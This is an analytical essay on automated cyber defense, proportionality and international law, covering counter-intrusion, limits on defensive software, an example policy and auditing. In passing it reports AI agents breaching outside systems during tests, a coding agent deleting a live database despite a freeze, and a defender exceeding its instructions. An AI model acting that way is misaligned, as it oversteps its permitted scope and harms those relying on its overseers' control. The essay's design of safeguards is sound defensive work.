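A learned defender has the same gap. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a simulated network, receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns which choices bring the largest total. Designers typically subtract points for each machine the attacker controls, each service that stops and each disruptive repair. If the simulation includes a server in B at all, it is usually as a source of hostile traffic, so the program cannot learn that a broadcaster depends on it. An engineer can see that a term is missing by reading a cost formula, but in a trained program the omission shows up only in what the program does.

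Most training also discounts later rewards, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ a little below 1. If γ is 0.99 and a step lasts 30 seconds, a loss one day later counts for less than a trillionth of its size. A reply from B that takes weeks, as replies between states often do, therefore has almost no effect on training.

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a well-known contest DARPA ran in 2016, teams scored points when their software patched its own flaws, kept its services running and exploited flaws in opponents' programs, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*. The winning system, Mayhem, decided without human help which teams to attack and how. Rewarding attacks was fair in a game among volunteers, and the scoring had no penalty for harming bystanders because there were none.

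A language-model defender gets its goal in words, and it may well have learned in training that taking a broadcaster off the air is serious. In effect, it fills in H and w on the spot with values that nobody has written down. The simulated crises suggest that rewording the prompt can change those values.

Designers have responded by limiting what such systems may do and making them justify it. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite surveys warning that unconstrained reasoning by language-model agents can raise operational risk. Their own system relies on reinforcement learning, but the same restrictions could surround a language model. It works in four stages:

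1. From past network records, the system learns a causal model, which represents what brings about what and tries to leave out events that merely occur together.
2. It converts the model into a one-way chart of investigation steps. The software can move only along the chart, so it cannot take a drastic action without first passing through the steps that gather evidence.
3. Two trained policies assess each move. The "Blue" one favors removing the threat and the "Red" one favors caution, and a divergence score measures how far they disagree.
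4. A second score combines the quality of the explanation, the sufficiency of the evidence and the agreement between the policies. It determines whether the software acts alone or passes the decision to a person.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. The system wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier systems. It caught 96.1% of attacks, and 99.7% of its alarms were correct.

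The last figure would not hold on an ordinary network. If all these rates come from the same test cases, about six in seven of those cases were attacks. If only one event in a thousand were hostile, the same error rates would make about 95% of the alarms false. Zhang and colleagues also report that the second score rises with the sufficiency of the evidence and the agreement of the policies, but this is unsurprising because the score includes both.

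For proportionality, the larger limit is that these results concern p, the chance that an attack is real, and not whether a response would do too much harm to others. Zhang and colleagues treat accurate detection and reliable response as separate properties. They warn that attackers can plant misleading signals to make an automated defense overreact, so an attacker who wanted the broadcaster silenced might get the port to do it. The chart of permitted steps seems more useful here. A designer could add a step that requires finding out who else uses a server before acting against it, and the software could not skip that step.

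### The case against automatic counter-intrusion

Lawyers have asked more directly whether software may strike back across a border at all. Tsagourias and Buchan (2018), in *Automatic Cyber Defence and the Laws of War*, examine programs that pursue an attacker to its own network to rescue stolen data or to disable the machines behind the attack. They also consider whether such a pursuit could set off an armed conflict in the legal sense. The argument that it cannot be lawful goes like this:

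1. Entering or damaging a system in another country breaches an obligation to that country unless the law supplies an excuse.
2. The main excuses are countermeasures, which need an unlawful act by a state, and self-defense, which needs an armed attack. The defender must therefore establish what happened and who is responsible.
3. The response must fit the injury or the defensive need, so the defender must also estimate the injury and foresee the effects of its reply.
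4. These findings take judgment in context, which software cannot supply in the time available.

In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, Stroppa defends nearly all of this and concludes that current systems are unlikely to satisfy any of the excuses. Each step can be challenged.

Wiping data on another state's network needs a legal justification. It is less certain that quietly looking around does, because governments disagree. The Australian Army Research Centre named only France and Iran as states whose positions suggest that any penetration of their networks violates sovereignty. The African Union's common position is similarly strict.

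Stroppa makes an exception for retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts that need no legal excuse. Software can refuse another state's traffic or watch an intruder in a decoy without judging proportionality. But one of her examples is a program that gains access to the adversary's network and leaves officials to decide whether to use that access. Under the French, Iranian or African position, gaining access would already be a breach.

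Software can match an internet address or a hardware serial number instantly, but connecting the machine to a government may take an informant's report or other evidence that was never on a network. People can do that work in advance. If A's analysts established last year that B's intelligence service runs a certain server, the port's software only has to recognize the server. That finding may be out of date, though, if someone else has taken over the machine since.

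Japan could plead necessity without attributing the operation to anyone, and Stroppa accepts that this plea might seem to suit automated defenders better than the other excuses. Japan would still have to show that an essential interest was in grave danger. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, notes that the interest must be essential, not the computer. An operation against a nuclear plant's systems might not gravely affect any essential interest, and eight hours of idle ships probably would not either. France also regards invoking necessity as a political decision for each case, which is hard to reconcile with a standing instruction to software.

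A countermeasure has to be commensurate with the injury "suffered", and 27 seconds into an intrusion the port has suffered one infected machine. A countermeasure sized to the $2 million outage would respond to harm the software has only forecast. Stopping the attack early widens the gap between the forecast and the actual injury, because the port then suffers less harm.

The effects of the reply are no easier to foresee. A flood of junk traffic can cause permanent losses, though it seems mild because the target recovers when the flood ends. If it slows a financial network, for example, investors miss trades they cannot make later. The defender therefore needs to know who it is targeting even when it uses this tool.

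Stroppa holds that nobody can encode qualitative assessments and human judgment in a computer program. This claim fits if-then rules well but language-model agents poorly, because they can read a legal position paper, a diplomatic cable and a network log and write a reasoned assessment of all three in seconds. The assessment may be bad, and the simulated crises give little reason for confidence. But unreliability is a weaker objection than impossibility, and better models may weaken it further.

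Part of the objection concerns authority rather than ability. Germany calls the finding of an armed attack "a political decision taken in the framework of international law". A program could forecast effects better than any minister and still have no authority to take that decision.

Officials might delegate the authority beforehand. The Australian Army Research Centre works through an invented defender called Chaos and accepts that, in principle, a state could authorize it to make these findings and that its use of force could be lawful self-defense. Chaos would have to do the following:

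- attribute the attack to a state, both factually and legally
- measure the destruction, injury and death, including effects outside the network
- establish that blocking had failed and that peaceful means were unavailable
- keep its own use of force proportionate

The paper doubts that anyone could code the political parts of this in advance.

As with hack-back, the need for speed is a reason to automate blocking but a weak reason to automate other responses. Before taking countermeasures, a state also has a duty to call on the other state to stop, which takes time. Stroppa reads the exception for urgent cases as waiving notice of the countermeasures but not this demand, although she notes that some scholars doubt the demand is required at all. Schmitt would accept a countermeasure without notice if the state could argue convincingly that it had no alternative, for example when it could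 defeat an attack on critical infrastructure only by exploiting an unknown flaw in the attacker's systems. Software could send the demand in a millisecond, but the other state's officials would still need time to read it and comply.

### Judging the tool by its effects

Schmitt and the Australian Army Research Centre both hold a state responsible for the effects of its autonomous tools, just as it is for any other tool, because people program them and decide to deploy them. O'Meara likewise treats international law as applying to old and new technologies alike. On this view, no rule forbids automatic counter-intrusion as such, so it may sometimes be lawful.

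In return for that freedom, a state that takes countermeasures based on a mistaken view is responsible for the result, according to the International Law Commission's commentary. Most of the Tallinn experts agreed, though they would excuse a reasonable mistake in self-defense, where hesitating may do much more harm. A minority would have excused reasonable mistakes in countermeasures too.

Schmitt argues against excusing a state for a reasonable mistake. Suppose A's countermeasure against B spreads to a third country and permanently disables systems there. If A were excused, the third country would have to bear its losses with no right to reparation. He adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more sensible it is to hold that state responsible for its mistakes. Intent makes little difference, because a state can violate another's sovereignty without meaning to. Only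 the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs requires an intention to coerce.

Whether an automated defender can respond lawfully depends on its error rates. Suppose a lawful counter-intrusion requires four findings: that a state committed an unlawful act, which state it was, how large a response is proportionate, and that the response won't spill over. If the software gets each right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all four right about 81% of the time. Nearly one in five automatic counter-intrusions would be a wrongful act by A, and a legal adviser who knew that would find it hard to approve the system.

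### Margulies's four precautions

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, agrees with sceptics that the software can be brittle, biased and impossible to explain, and that the people supervising it tend to trust it too much. He would still let states use the software and give them some latitude about the result, because he thinks a strict rule rewards whoever attacks first.

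Margulies argues that nobody can match a cyber response exactly to an injury, so a state that must never overshoot has to aim low, and its response will often be too weak to change the attacker's behavior. If effects can turn out 50% larger than planned, a state responding to $2 million of harm would have to plan for about $1.3 million. He cites the Air Services tribunal's remark about approximation in support and borrows the term "margin of appreciation" from the European Court of Human Rights. If one state carries out a series of small attacks, he would let the victim add them up and inflict harm equal to the total plus a reasonable increment.

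That increment is a response factor above 1. If two states each add 20%, the harm grows by a factor of 1.44 in every exchange and about six after five exchanges, even if neither miscounts the harm. The weak reply that Margulies wants to avoid, $1.3 million for $2 million, is a factor of 0.65, close to the 0.67 that kept the exchange stable when both sides overcounted by half. He does set a ceiling. After a damaging attack on one defense plant, the victim could hit several of the attacker's plants or briefly cut the power to its military, but it could not destroy the national grid. Several plants for one is still a generous margin, and the other side would presumably claim the same.

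A state earns this latitude only by taking every feasible precaution. Margulies names four, which he treats as evidence of due care under existing law. He expects them to become duties in their own right as the law develops.

He argues that a state has a duty, wherever feasible, to map its adversary's networks before any attack, by espionage if necessary. In his example, Arcadia plants software in Pacifica's government networks. When Pacifica attacks, the software identifies the source and launches attacks of corresponding scale and importance. Without the software, Arcadia might have blamed a third country.

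The example solves the attribution problem but creates a worse one. Pacifica may find the implant first, and a program that can attack on command looks like preparation for war. The Australian Army Research Centre describes almost the same situation from the other side. In its scenario, Chaos discovers a rival's hidden access to power grids and dams during a period of tension, and the Centre considers an automatic response extremely problematic. If both countries followed Margulies's advice, each would have a program ready to attack inside the other's network and a defender at home looking for such programs. His rule that Arcadia should, if it can, replace an implant that Pacifica removes would not reduce the tension.

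**Coordination** means that the defender should check its conclusions with several different methods. Margulies illustrates the danger of relying on one source with the Boeing 737 Max, whose software forced the nose down based on a single sensor. If three detectors are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If they all learned from the same data and share the same blind spot, the error rate stays near 5%. Agreement among detectors also helps establish whose network it is, but not how much the network's users would lose.

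**Repair.** A state that damages bystanders should help fix the damage, perhaps by supplying a software patch through a neutral body modeled on the Red Cross. A prompt repair would reduce the harm that counts against the state, though losses before the repair would still count. Margulies concedes that this is the least practical of the four and the furthest from existing law, and he suggests that the other three might be enough. The owner of the server in B would also have to trust software from the people who had just broken into it.

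After an operation that may have broken the law, independent reviewers with technical expertise should find out why the software acted as it did. They can change its inputs one at a time to see which changes alter its decision, or build a simpler model that reproduces its choices. The state then has to act on what they find.

People do most of this work, some long before the intrusion and some afterwards. Margulies's defender largely carries out a judgment that its owners have already prepared. That could work against a known adversary whose networks a state has studied for years, but it would not help the port, whose software has never encountered the server in B and has no information about the broadcaster.

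### When nobody ordered the intrusion

In the summer of 2026, AI agents reached outside systems during security tests. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) calls the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta an early warning. To the software guarding one of those outside systems, the event would have looked like any other intrusion, and it is hard to say what the software should have concluded.

An automated defender could conclude very little about an intruder's intent from persistence. Defenders have long treated persistence as a sign of a determined enemy, since a person who keeps adapting after each failure presumably wants something. But AI agents routinely adapt after failure, including those that stray into a system by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of hostile intrusions are persistent but only 10% of accidental ones are. If the two kinds are equally common, a persistent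 intruder is hostile 89% of the time. If stray agents make 70% of accidental intrusions persistent, the figure drops to 53%, barely above the 50% expected without that evidence.

Responsibility is a separate matter. Baldoni writes that investigators need to determine whether someone ordered an agent's harmful behavior, whether the agent acted unexpectedly on its own, or whether it malfunctioned or fell into someone else's hands. The legal consequences differ sharply. If a state ordered the intrusion and the intrusion breaches international law, the state may face countermeasures. If a private company's agent strayed during a test, the company may owe compensation, but its government has normally done nothing that would justify a countermeasure. If the agent belonged to a government agency, the state could be responsible for violating sovereignty even though nobody intended it. If an outsider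 hijacked the agent, tracing it to its owner would identify a victim, not the attacker.

A test that goes wrong and a deliberate attack can look identical in the target's logs. Whoever ran the attacking agent holds the evidence that distinguishes them, such as the instructions the agent received. A defender that excused every apparent test would encourage states to disguise their attacks as tests, and investigators might need weeks to rule out such a disguise.

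None of this affects blocking and isolating, which work the same way whatever the intruder's purpose. Baldoni would let governments authorize defensive agents in advance to block connections, revoke credentials, isolate systems and redirect traffic almost instantly, but would require government authorization to enter an adversary's or a third country's systems. He adds that the company hosting an agent may be able to stop it directly. A counter-intrusion could therefore damage the one party able to end the intrusion at once, perhaps after a telephone call.

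A defensive agent can also exceed its instructions. If the port's software was told to work only on the port's network and entered the server in B anyway, B's officials would see an intrusion by a state-run port. A could explain that the software had exceeded its instructions. Even if that were true, B would have no way to check it, and on Schmitt's view it would not excuse the violation.

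## How restraint could be written into a system

An instruction to "respond proportionately" leaves a program to decide how to weigh the harm of a stalled port or a silenced broadcaster. Builders can instead set limits on what the software does, where, for how long and how often. Both sides can check whether one side's software kept to such limits without agreeing on how to measure harm.

### Limits that need no shared scale

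The simplest limit is a list of outcomes the software may never cause, such as a death or a hospital shutdown. The White House memorandum of August 2026 takes this approach with its ban on "Critical Outcomes". A and B don't have to agree on how bad each outcome is. But software chooses actions, and it can't reliably predict their outcomes. Deleting one file on an unfamiliar server might stop a clinic's appointments, and nobody at the port would know.

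Builders can reduce guesswork by listing which actions defensive software may take and on which targets. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only within a defined set of conditions. A company writes down which assets, times, kinds of data and responses its software may handle, and which it may not. In one of the paper's scenarios, clocks drift during maintenance and employees' time-based login codes stop working. The software mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and revokes everybody's credentials. The remedy is to prohibit the software from revoking credentials en masse but still allow milder responses, such as slowing down logins. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks actions the builders didn't think to forbid.

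Builders can also limit software to effects that it can undo and that end by themselves. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) lets an agent cut a live session on its own but requires a person's authorization to wipe data or destroy a credential. For each action it proposes, the agent must write a reversal script that an analyst can run with one click. It also tests each action on a simulated copy of the network first, to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only working DNS server, which translates domain names into IP addresses.

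*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, treats reversibility as the most important test of whether a machine may act alone. It describes a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. A stored snapshot made it possible to recover the database.

Reversing a technical change does not reverse its consequences. A broadcaster that comes back on air on Monday has still missed Sunday's election results. The simulated copy doesn't help abroad either, since the port has no model of the server in B. Short time limits are the best answer, because B loses roughly an hour of service if a one-hour suspension goes wrong. An intruder can wait out the hour, but if the software renews the suspension twelve times, B loses half a day, so renewals need a limit too. The undo script also has to work, and Kang and colleagues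 would suspend the software's authority whenever a rehearsal fails or takes too long.

Another limit restricts the software to the machine the attacker is using at that moment. It may not strike a server the attacker left last week, or an unrelated target chosen for its value. In the port case this achieves little by itself, because the machine in use also hosts the broadcaster and the 400 firms, and the limit would still allow the software to wipe it. The limit has to be narrower, allowing action only against the attacker's own account, files and running programs.

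The FBI acted narrowly in April 2021, after hackers had left remote-control programs called web shells on hundreds of American email servers. Under a warrant, agents copied each web shell as evidence and then sent a command to uninstall it. They did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in. Sven Herpig, a German specialist in cybersecurity policy, counts the operation a success in *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (2021), but points out that the hackers could have returned the same way.

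A rule could also require the software to choose the least harmful action that stops the intrusion. The builder would then have to rank actions by severity, and nobody disputes the order of most pairs. Blocking an address is milder than freezing a program on someone else's server, which is milder than wiping the server. It is harder to rank refusing all traffic from the server in B, which hurts any firm that ships through the port, against freezing one program on that server, which hurts no firm but offends B's government. A builder might settle this by always preferring action on the port's own network, which in effect puts B's government ahead of B's firms.

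The word "stops" also needs a definition. In the earlier cost calculation, the wipe prevented slightly more of the outage than blocking and isolating did, so software using a loose definition could classify the wipe as necessary. A tighter definition might require that the attacker has no live connection and has infected no new machine for five minutes. The software would then move to a harsher step only after a milder one had visibly failed. An attacker who wants an overreaction can keep the intrusion going to push the software toward harsher steps, so a person has to decide whether to take the last ones.

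A cap limits how often a system can respond. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists the shortage of mechanisms to prevent escalation between agents that adapt to each other as a gap in current research. A cap is crude, but it works even when nobody knows who started the exchange. If A's software may enter foreign systems only once in 24 hours, its fifth entry comes at least four days after its first, even if B's software always answers in 30 seconds. An attacker might bait the software into using its one entry on a decoy before launching the real attack. This matters little if the cap covers only counter-intrusion and the software can still block attacks without limit. A cap also doesn't limit the harm each response does, since wiping a system counts as only one response.

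Finally, a system can leave every response above a set level to a person. Fixed rules suit this well. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends them for protecting listed addresses and for requiring approval of medium-risk responses, because an inspector can read them and test them at their boundaries.

Human approval can fail as a safeguard because people who oversee a usually reliable machine stop checking it, experts included, according to research cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The paper hypothesizes that at high volume, auditing a sample of tightly limited automatic actions would catch more errors than approving every one. Approval is therefore most useful for rare actions. A defender may block thousands of connections a day, but it should need to enter a foreign server perhaps once in several years. For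 such rare decisions, the paper recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Kang and colleagues propose measuring whether oversight is real by the probability that a qualified person could override the action in the time available, estimated partly from how quickly staff acknowledged past alerts.

### Several scales at once

All of these limits could still allow a heavy response to a trivial attack, because none compares the two harms. A rule can make that comparison without an exchange rate between dollars and hours. Its authors declare a list of scales, and the software approves a response only if it ranks no higher than the injury on every one:

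approve r only if sᵢ(r) ≤ sᵢ(injury) for every scale i on the list

The rule uses only the order of the scores, so changing the wipe's score from 4 to 40 does not affect the result. The table applies the rule to the invented port scores and adds a fourth scale, on which any entry by a foreign government scores 5.

| Scale | Outage at the port | Entering the server in B | Wiping the server in B |
|---|---|---|---|
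| Money lost | $2 million | $20,000 (pass) | $300,000 (pass) |
| User-hours lost | 40,000 | 100 (pass) | 20,000 (pass) |
| Intrusion on state functions | 2 | 1 (pass) | 4 (fail) |
| Entry by a foreign government | 0 | 5 (fail) | 5 (fail) |

If the list of harms the software counts contains only money and user-hours, the software is allowed to wipe the server. Adding intrusion on state functions to the list blocks the wipe but still permits entry. Adding the foreign-entry scale as well blocks both. The events are the same in each case, so whether a response is judged proportional depends on which harms are listed.

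The outage scores 0 for foreign entry because nobody has shown that a government caused it. If A could prove that B's intelligence service was responsible, the outage would also score 5, and entering the server would pass again. The result can therefore depend entirely on attribution, even though the scale appears to measure harm.

Moving the judgment into the list lets people make it before the event, in a document that B can read, and A and B could negotiate a list without agreeing on any weights. But each added scale can only turn approvals into refusals, so B could keep adding scales until no response passed. Even an honest list can be too strict. If intruders steal files without interrupting any service, the injury is zero user-hours, so the response may not interrupt any service for even a minute. Allowing a small tolerance fixes that, but the two sides may then disagree about its size.

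The rule also depends on when the harm is measured. If only harm already suffered counts, an entry that costs B $20,000 fails the rule until the outage has lasted about five minutes, though this delay does little harm if blocking starts at once. Counting forecast harm would let the software act sooner, but a high enough forecast could then justify almost any response.

Small responses can also add up. A hundred and one entries at $20,000 each would pass individually but together exceed the $2 million outage, so the rule needs a running total or a cap.

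### Leaving room for miscounting

A response factor k below 1 leaves a margin for error. If k is 0.5, the software may inflict at most half the loss of money and user-hours that it estimates its own side has suffered. A ranking cannot be halved, so when harms are only ranked, the response must rank at least one place below the injury.

If one side returns half the harm it counts (k = 0.5) and the other returns all of it, the exchange does not escalate as long as the factors by which the two sides miscount harm multiply to no more than 2. In the finger-pressing experiment, the force would have stayed roughly level if one volunteer in each pair had returned half of what they felt.

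The margin weakens deterrence. If attackers expect the port to identify and answer them 60% of the time, an attack that does $2 million of damage costs the attacker an average of $1.2 million with k at 1 and $600,000 with k at 0.5. The full reply would deter someone who stands to gain $900,000, but the half reply would not. The port can't make up the difference by answering more often, since it would have to answer 120% of attacks.

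How much this matters depends on whether cyber replies deter anyone. The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), a public statement by Britain's unit for offensive cyber operations, concedes there is limited evidence that cyber operations are a main contributor to deterrence. Herpig warns that leaving an attack unanswered may make attackers bolder. But a half-sized reply still answers the attack, and blocking reduces what the attacker gains. The margin seems worthwhile for software, which would otherwise repeat the same miscount in every exchange.

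### An example policy

The invented policy below combines these limits for the port's software. The strongest action it allows abroad is freezing the attacker's running program for an hour.

1. On the port's own network, the software may block and isolate at once. Each measure ends after 24 hours unless a person renews it.
2. If the intrusion continues, staff ask B's authorities and the hosting company to stop it, and wait two hours.
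3. The software may then propose a freeze. It may never delete, wipe or copy itself.
4. Staff must know who else uses the machine, and the freeze must not interrupt them.
5. Either B consents, or analysts are at least "very certain" that B's own government is behind the intrusion.
6. The freeze may cost at most half the money and user-hours lost so far, and must rank lower than the injury on intrusion.
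7. The port may enter foreign systems once in 30 days. Two authorized people must approve, and A tells B afterwards.

```
on intrusion:
    block source, isolate infected machines (24 hours)
    wait 5 minutes
    if intrusion stopped: record, end

    staff ask B and hosting company to act
    wait 2 hours
    if intrusion stopped: record, end

    plan = freeze attacker's program (1 hour)
    if other users unknown:                    refuse, end
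    if plan interrupts other users:            refuse, end
    if no consent from B
       and attribution to B < "very certain":  refuse, end
    if plan.money > 0.5 * money lost so far:   refuse, end
    if plan.hours > 0.5 * hours lost so far:   refuse, end
    if plan.intrusion >= injury.intrusion:     refuse, end
    if foreign entry in last 30 days:          refuse, end

    if two authorized people approve:
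        carry out plan
        tell B what A did and why
    record result
```

In the first event, an intruder stops the port's cargo system and keeps returning from new addresses, all relayed through the server in B. Blocking those addresses does not keep him out, and B does not reply to the request. Three hours into the outage, the port has lost $750,000 and 15,000 user-hours, and the event ranks 2 for intrusion. The limits are therefore $375,000, 7,500 user-hours and a rank of 1. Freezing the program scores $20,000, 100 user-hours and a rank of 1, the same as entering the server did. Analysts have followed this intruder for a year and are very certain that he works for B's intelligence service. They also know about the broadcaster and the 400 firms, which the freeze leaves running. Two officials approve, staff use the hour to close the way in, and A informs B.

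The second event looks the same on the port's screens and causes the same losses. This time some of the evidence points to B's intelligence service and some to a criminal gang that rents servers, and the analysts call their attribution "fairly uncertain". B doesn't reply. The freeze would pass on every scale, but the software blocks it because the attribution is too uncertain. If nothing else works, the port stays shut for another five hours and loses a further $1.25 million. A accepts that loss to avoid breaking into systems in a country that may have done nothing. A would lose less if it could reach the hosting company and get it to suspend the intruder's account.

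The attribution check also serves the same purpose as the foreign-entry scale. If B consents, the entry no longer wrongs B. If B's government caused the outage, the outage also scores 5. B could still object that A was wrong to be "very certain", and no rule in A's software can settle that dispute.

A language model could gather the evidence, but fixed code should run the checks. In *PocketAgents* (2026), for example, language-model agents investigate, and separate software acts only on reports in the required format. The 18 trials resulted in 13 blocks, four rejected reports and one valid decision to do nothing. The format check can't detect a well-formed report that is wrong, such as one that lists the server's only user as the attacker.

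### What governments and researchers have proposed

The National Cyber Force says its operations are accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountable means that they are legal and ethical, that ministers approve them, and that judges and a parliamentary committee oversee them. Precise means well timed and well targeted. Calibrated means that planners carefully assess an operation's impact, including whether it might cause escalation. The force also wants predictable and controllable tools.

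These are standards for people, and "calibrated" would be the hardest to turn into code. A commentary from the Irregular Warfare Initiative argues that it is unclear how to calibrate a proportionate operation in practice, and that an act one state thinks minor may cause needless escalation. The force admits that it often struggles to measure effects. It can tell that a device has stopped working more easily than how that affected the adversary's plans. Unlike the example policy, it also keeps destructive operations as an option.

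Herpig's safeguards are closer to rules. His 2021 paper, which covers operations by governments, proposes six:

- Keep the scope narrow, ideally within the defender's own country.
- Pass a specific law that requires impact assessments, oversight and records that auditors can check.
- Vet the tools and their suppliers.
- Follow international law.
- Act only where there is a clear public interest, such as a threat to critical infrastructure or elections.
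- Build confidence with other states, for example by discussing such operations with allies in advance.

The impact assessment must explain why the operation is the least intrusive of the promising options, what would happen if the government did nothing, and which conditions would halt it. Operations abroad without the host's cooperation need approval from the top of government. In an emergency, officials may act first, and a court reviews their actions afterwards. Herpig also wants kill switches on automated measures and two-person control of manual ones.

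In a second paper, *Toward Operational Norms*, Herpig (2023) ranks places by how readily a government should act there, with its own territory first and uninvolved countries last. Action in an adversary's territory can be acceptable if attribution is solid and the response is proportionate. Country B could count as an adversary or as uninvolved, depending on whether its government is involved. Herpig acknowledges that the ranking assumes correct attribution. He also repeats his earlier warning that the indicators "cannot be hard coded with risk levels" and that officials must decide case by case. That is a fair objection to any policy like the one above if it replaces officials, but it has less force against a policy that only stops software from acting before officials have reviewed the case.

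Herpig and the National Cyber Force disagree about secrecy. The force generally does not acknowledge its operations, and sometimes intends the target never to realize that a cyber operation caused its trouble. Herpig wants the target, at a minimum, to understand afterwards that the operation was a response, and suggests leaving contact details in the code. Herpig's approach is safer when the two sides count harm differently, because the target can't recognize a measured reply if it doesn't know that it is a reply.

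The 2026 proposals deal with software that acts alone. Baldoni wants governments to set thresholds in advance, below which companies may take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as suspending an AI agent they host. Public authorities would handle anything further. He also says governments need enough technical skill to judge a company's assessments, or their authority is only nominal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a similar "action envelope" that a named person sets and answers for. The envelope can include blocking an address with automatic expiry. Attacking a live target requires approval for that target and a time limit, and only people may widen the envelope.

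Kang and colleagues allow one questionable exception for ransomware. If the signs of an attack are strong and a fresh check shows that the system is sound, the software may temporarily isolate important machines that are normally off limits. Their scenarios include a false alarm in which an approved bulk file transfer looks like ransomware and the software cuts off a service that customers depend on. They would require two independent signs of ransomware before any isolation, but an attacker who knows the rule might fake both.

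Bearman (2026), in *AI-Cyber Operations*, applies similar caution to AI agents in the American program for contractors. His guardrails include reports to Congress whenever an AI operation exceeds its limits, and he would adjust them as methods of controlling AI improve.

These proposals would all require software to have separate permission before it acts outside the systems its owner controls. So far, they are supported by little more than agreement among experts. Kang and colleagues analyzed two hypothetical failures but took no measurements from real security teams, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no experiment of its own.

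### Attacks just below the limit

Attackers can use written limits to work out how much they can get away with. Under the example policy, a freeze that costs B $20,000 requires at least $40,000 of harm at the port. Someone who does $35,000 of damage every month costs the port $420,000 a year without ever triggering an entry. An intruder who only copies files, without stopping any service, ranks 1 for intrusion and can never trigger one. Publishing a list of protected targets may also tempt attackers to route their traffic through a hospital.

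One remedy is to add up the harm from the same source over a year, so that the second $35,000 attack takes the total past the limit. This requires good evidence that the attacks share a source. Another remedy is to publish the kind of harm that could bring a response and keep the figures private. Herpig favors something like this when he describes a public-interest threshold as a red line that still leaves a government room for strategic ambiguity. A defender could also draw its threshold at random from a range, so that no attacker could aim just below it. But A would then find it awkward to explain to B that it entered B's server because of a randomly chosen threshold.

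Vagueness about the limits also defeats much of their purpose, because B can tell that an entry was restrained only if it knows roughly what A's software may do. Otherwise B has to plan for the worst. A reasonable compromise would be for A to publish the forbidden actions, the approval steps and the promise to notify, and keep the dollar figures for auditors.

The objection is strongest against a defender that relies on threats. The port relies mostly on blocking, which has no threshold, so an attacker who stays below the limit still loses his connection and has to start again. If he stays at $35,000 a month to avoid a reply, the limit has deterred him from causing a $2 million outage.

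## How restraint could be audited

An auditor can check whether A stayed within its limits only if A keeps enough evidence to reconstruct each response. The port's ordinary logs would record when its software froze a program on a server in B, but not why anyone blamed B's government, how much harm the staff expected to cause, or which milder steps had already failed.

### The record

The table gives a sample record for the first of the two invented events, in which an intruder working through the server in B keeps the port's cargo system down. The losses, limits and forecasts match the earlier figures, and the other details are also fictional.

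| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Injury at 09:00 | Outage since 06:00. $750,000 and 15,000 user-hours lost, rank 2 for intrusion |
| Attribution: machine | Server in B, from connection logs |
| Attribution: person and state | B's intelligence service, "very certain". The intruder reused tools and passwords that analysts have followed for a year |
| Rival explanations | A gang renting the server; a third country copying B's tools. Analysts rejected both because the passwords have never appeared elsewhere |
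| Other users | A broadcaster and 400 firms, from two independent sources |
| Options rejected | Blocking alone: the intruder returned from 14 new addresses. Request to B and the hosting company at 06:10: no reply by 08:10. Wiping: forbidden |
| Rule applied | Policy version 7. Limits of $375,000, 7,500 user-hours and rank 1 |
| Predicted effects | $20,000, 100 user-hours, rank 1, no interruption to other users |
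| Approval | Two named officials, 09:04 and 09:06 |
| Action | One program frozen from 09:07 to 10:07. A told B at 10:30 |
| Observed the same day | The intruder's traffic stopped within two seconds. The broadcaster's site stayed up |
| Observed after 11 days | The intruder had hidden his program inside a parcel firm's ordering software, so the firm took no orders for an hour. Revised cost: $32,000, 240 user-hours, rank 1 |

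The staff should complete every entry down to the approval before the freeze begins, and immediately send a copy to someone outside the port who has no reason to alter it. Otherwise an official who hears about the parcel firm on day 11 will be tempted to believe they had expected it.

An auditor would probably find the decision sound. The staff had looked up the other users and tried milder steps, and even the revised cost is under a tenth of the money limit. But the freeze interrupted another user, which the policy forbids, so the auditor should still count it as a violation. If the auditor excuses it as bad luck, nobody at the port will learn that intruders hide inside other firms' software. On Schmitt's view of mistakes, A would be responsible for the lost orders anyway.

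The port should also record the proposals its checks refused. If the software proposed forty freezes in a year and the checks stopped thirty-nine, its judgment is much worse than one successful freeze suggests.

An auditor can rerun a scripted defender on the same evidence and get the same answer. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* rates the most autonomous systems "hard to audit", partly because their behavior is harder to predict. To let an auditor rerun a language model's decision many times, the port would have to keep the exact model version, instructions and evidence. If the model proposes the freeze in 95 of 100 reruns, its proposal was at least stable, but if it does so in only 50, the port acted on something close to a coin toss, even if the written explanation was good.

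### Testing before use

Much of the example policy can be audited without statistics. Its code makes seven pass-or-fail checks before a freeze, so an inspector can run all 128 combinations in seconds, along with values just above and below each limit. The information that goes into the checks is uncertain: who the attacker is, who else uses the server, and how much harm a freeze will cause.

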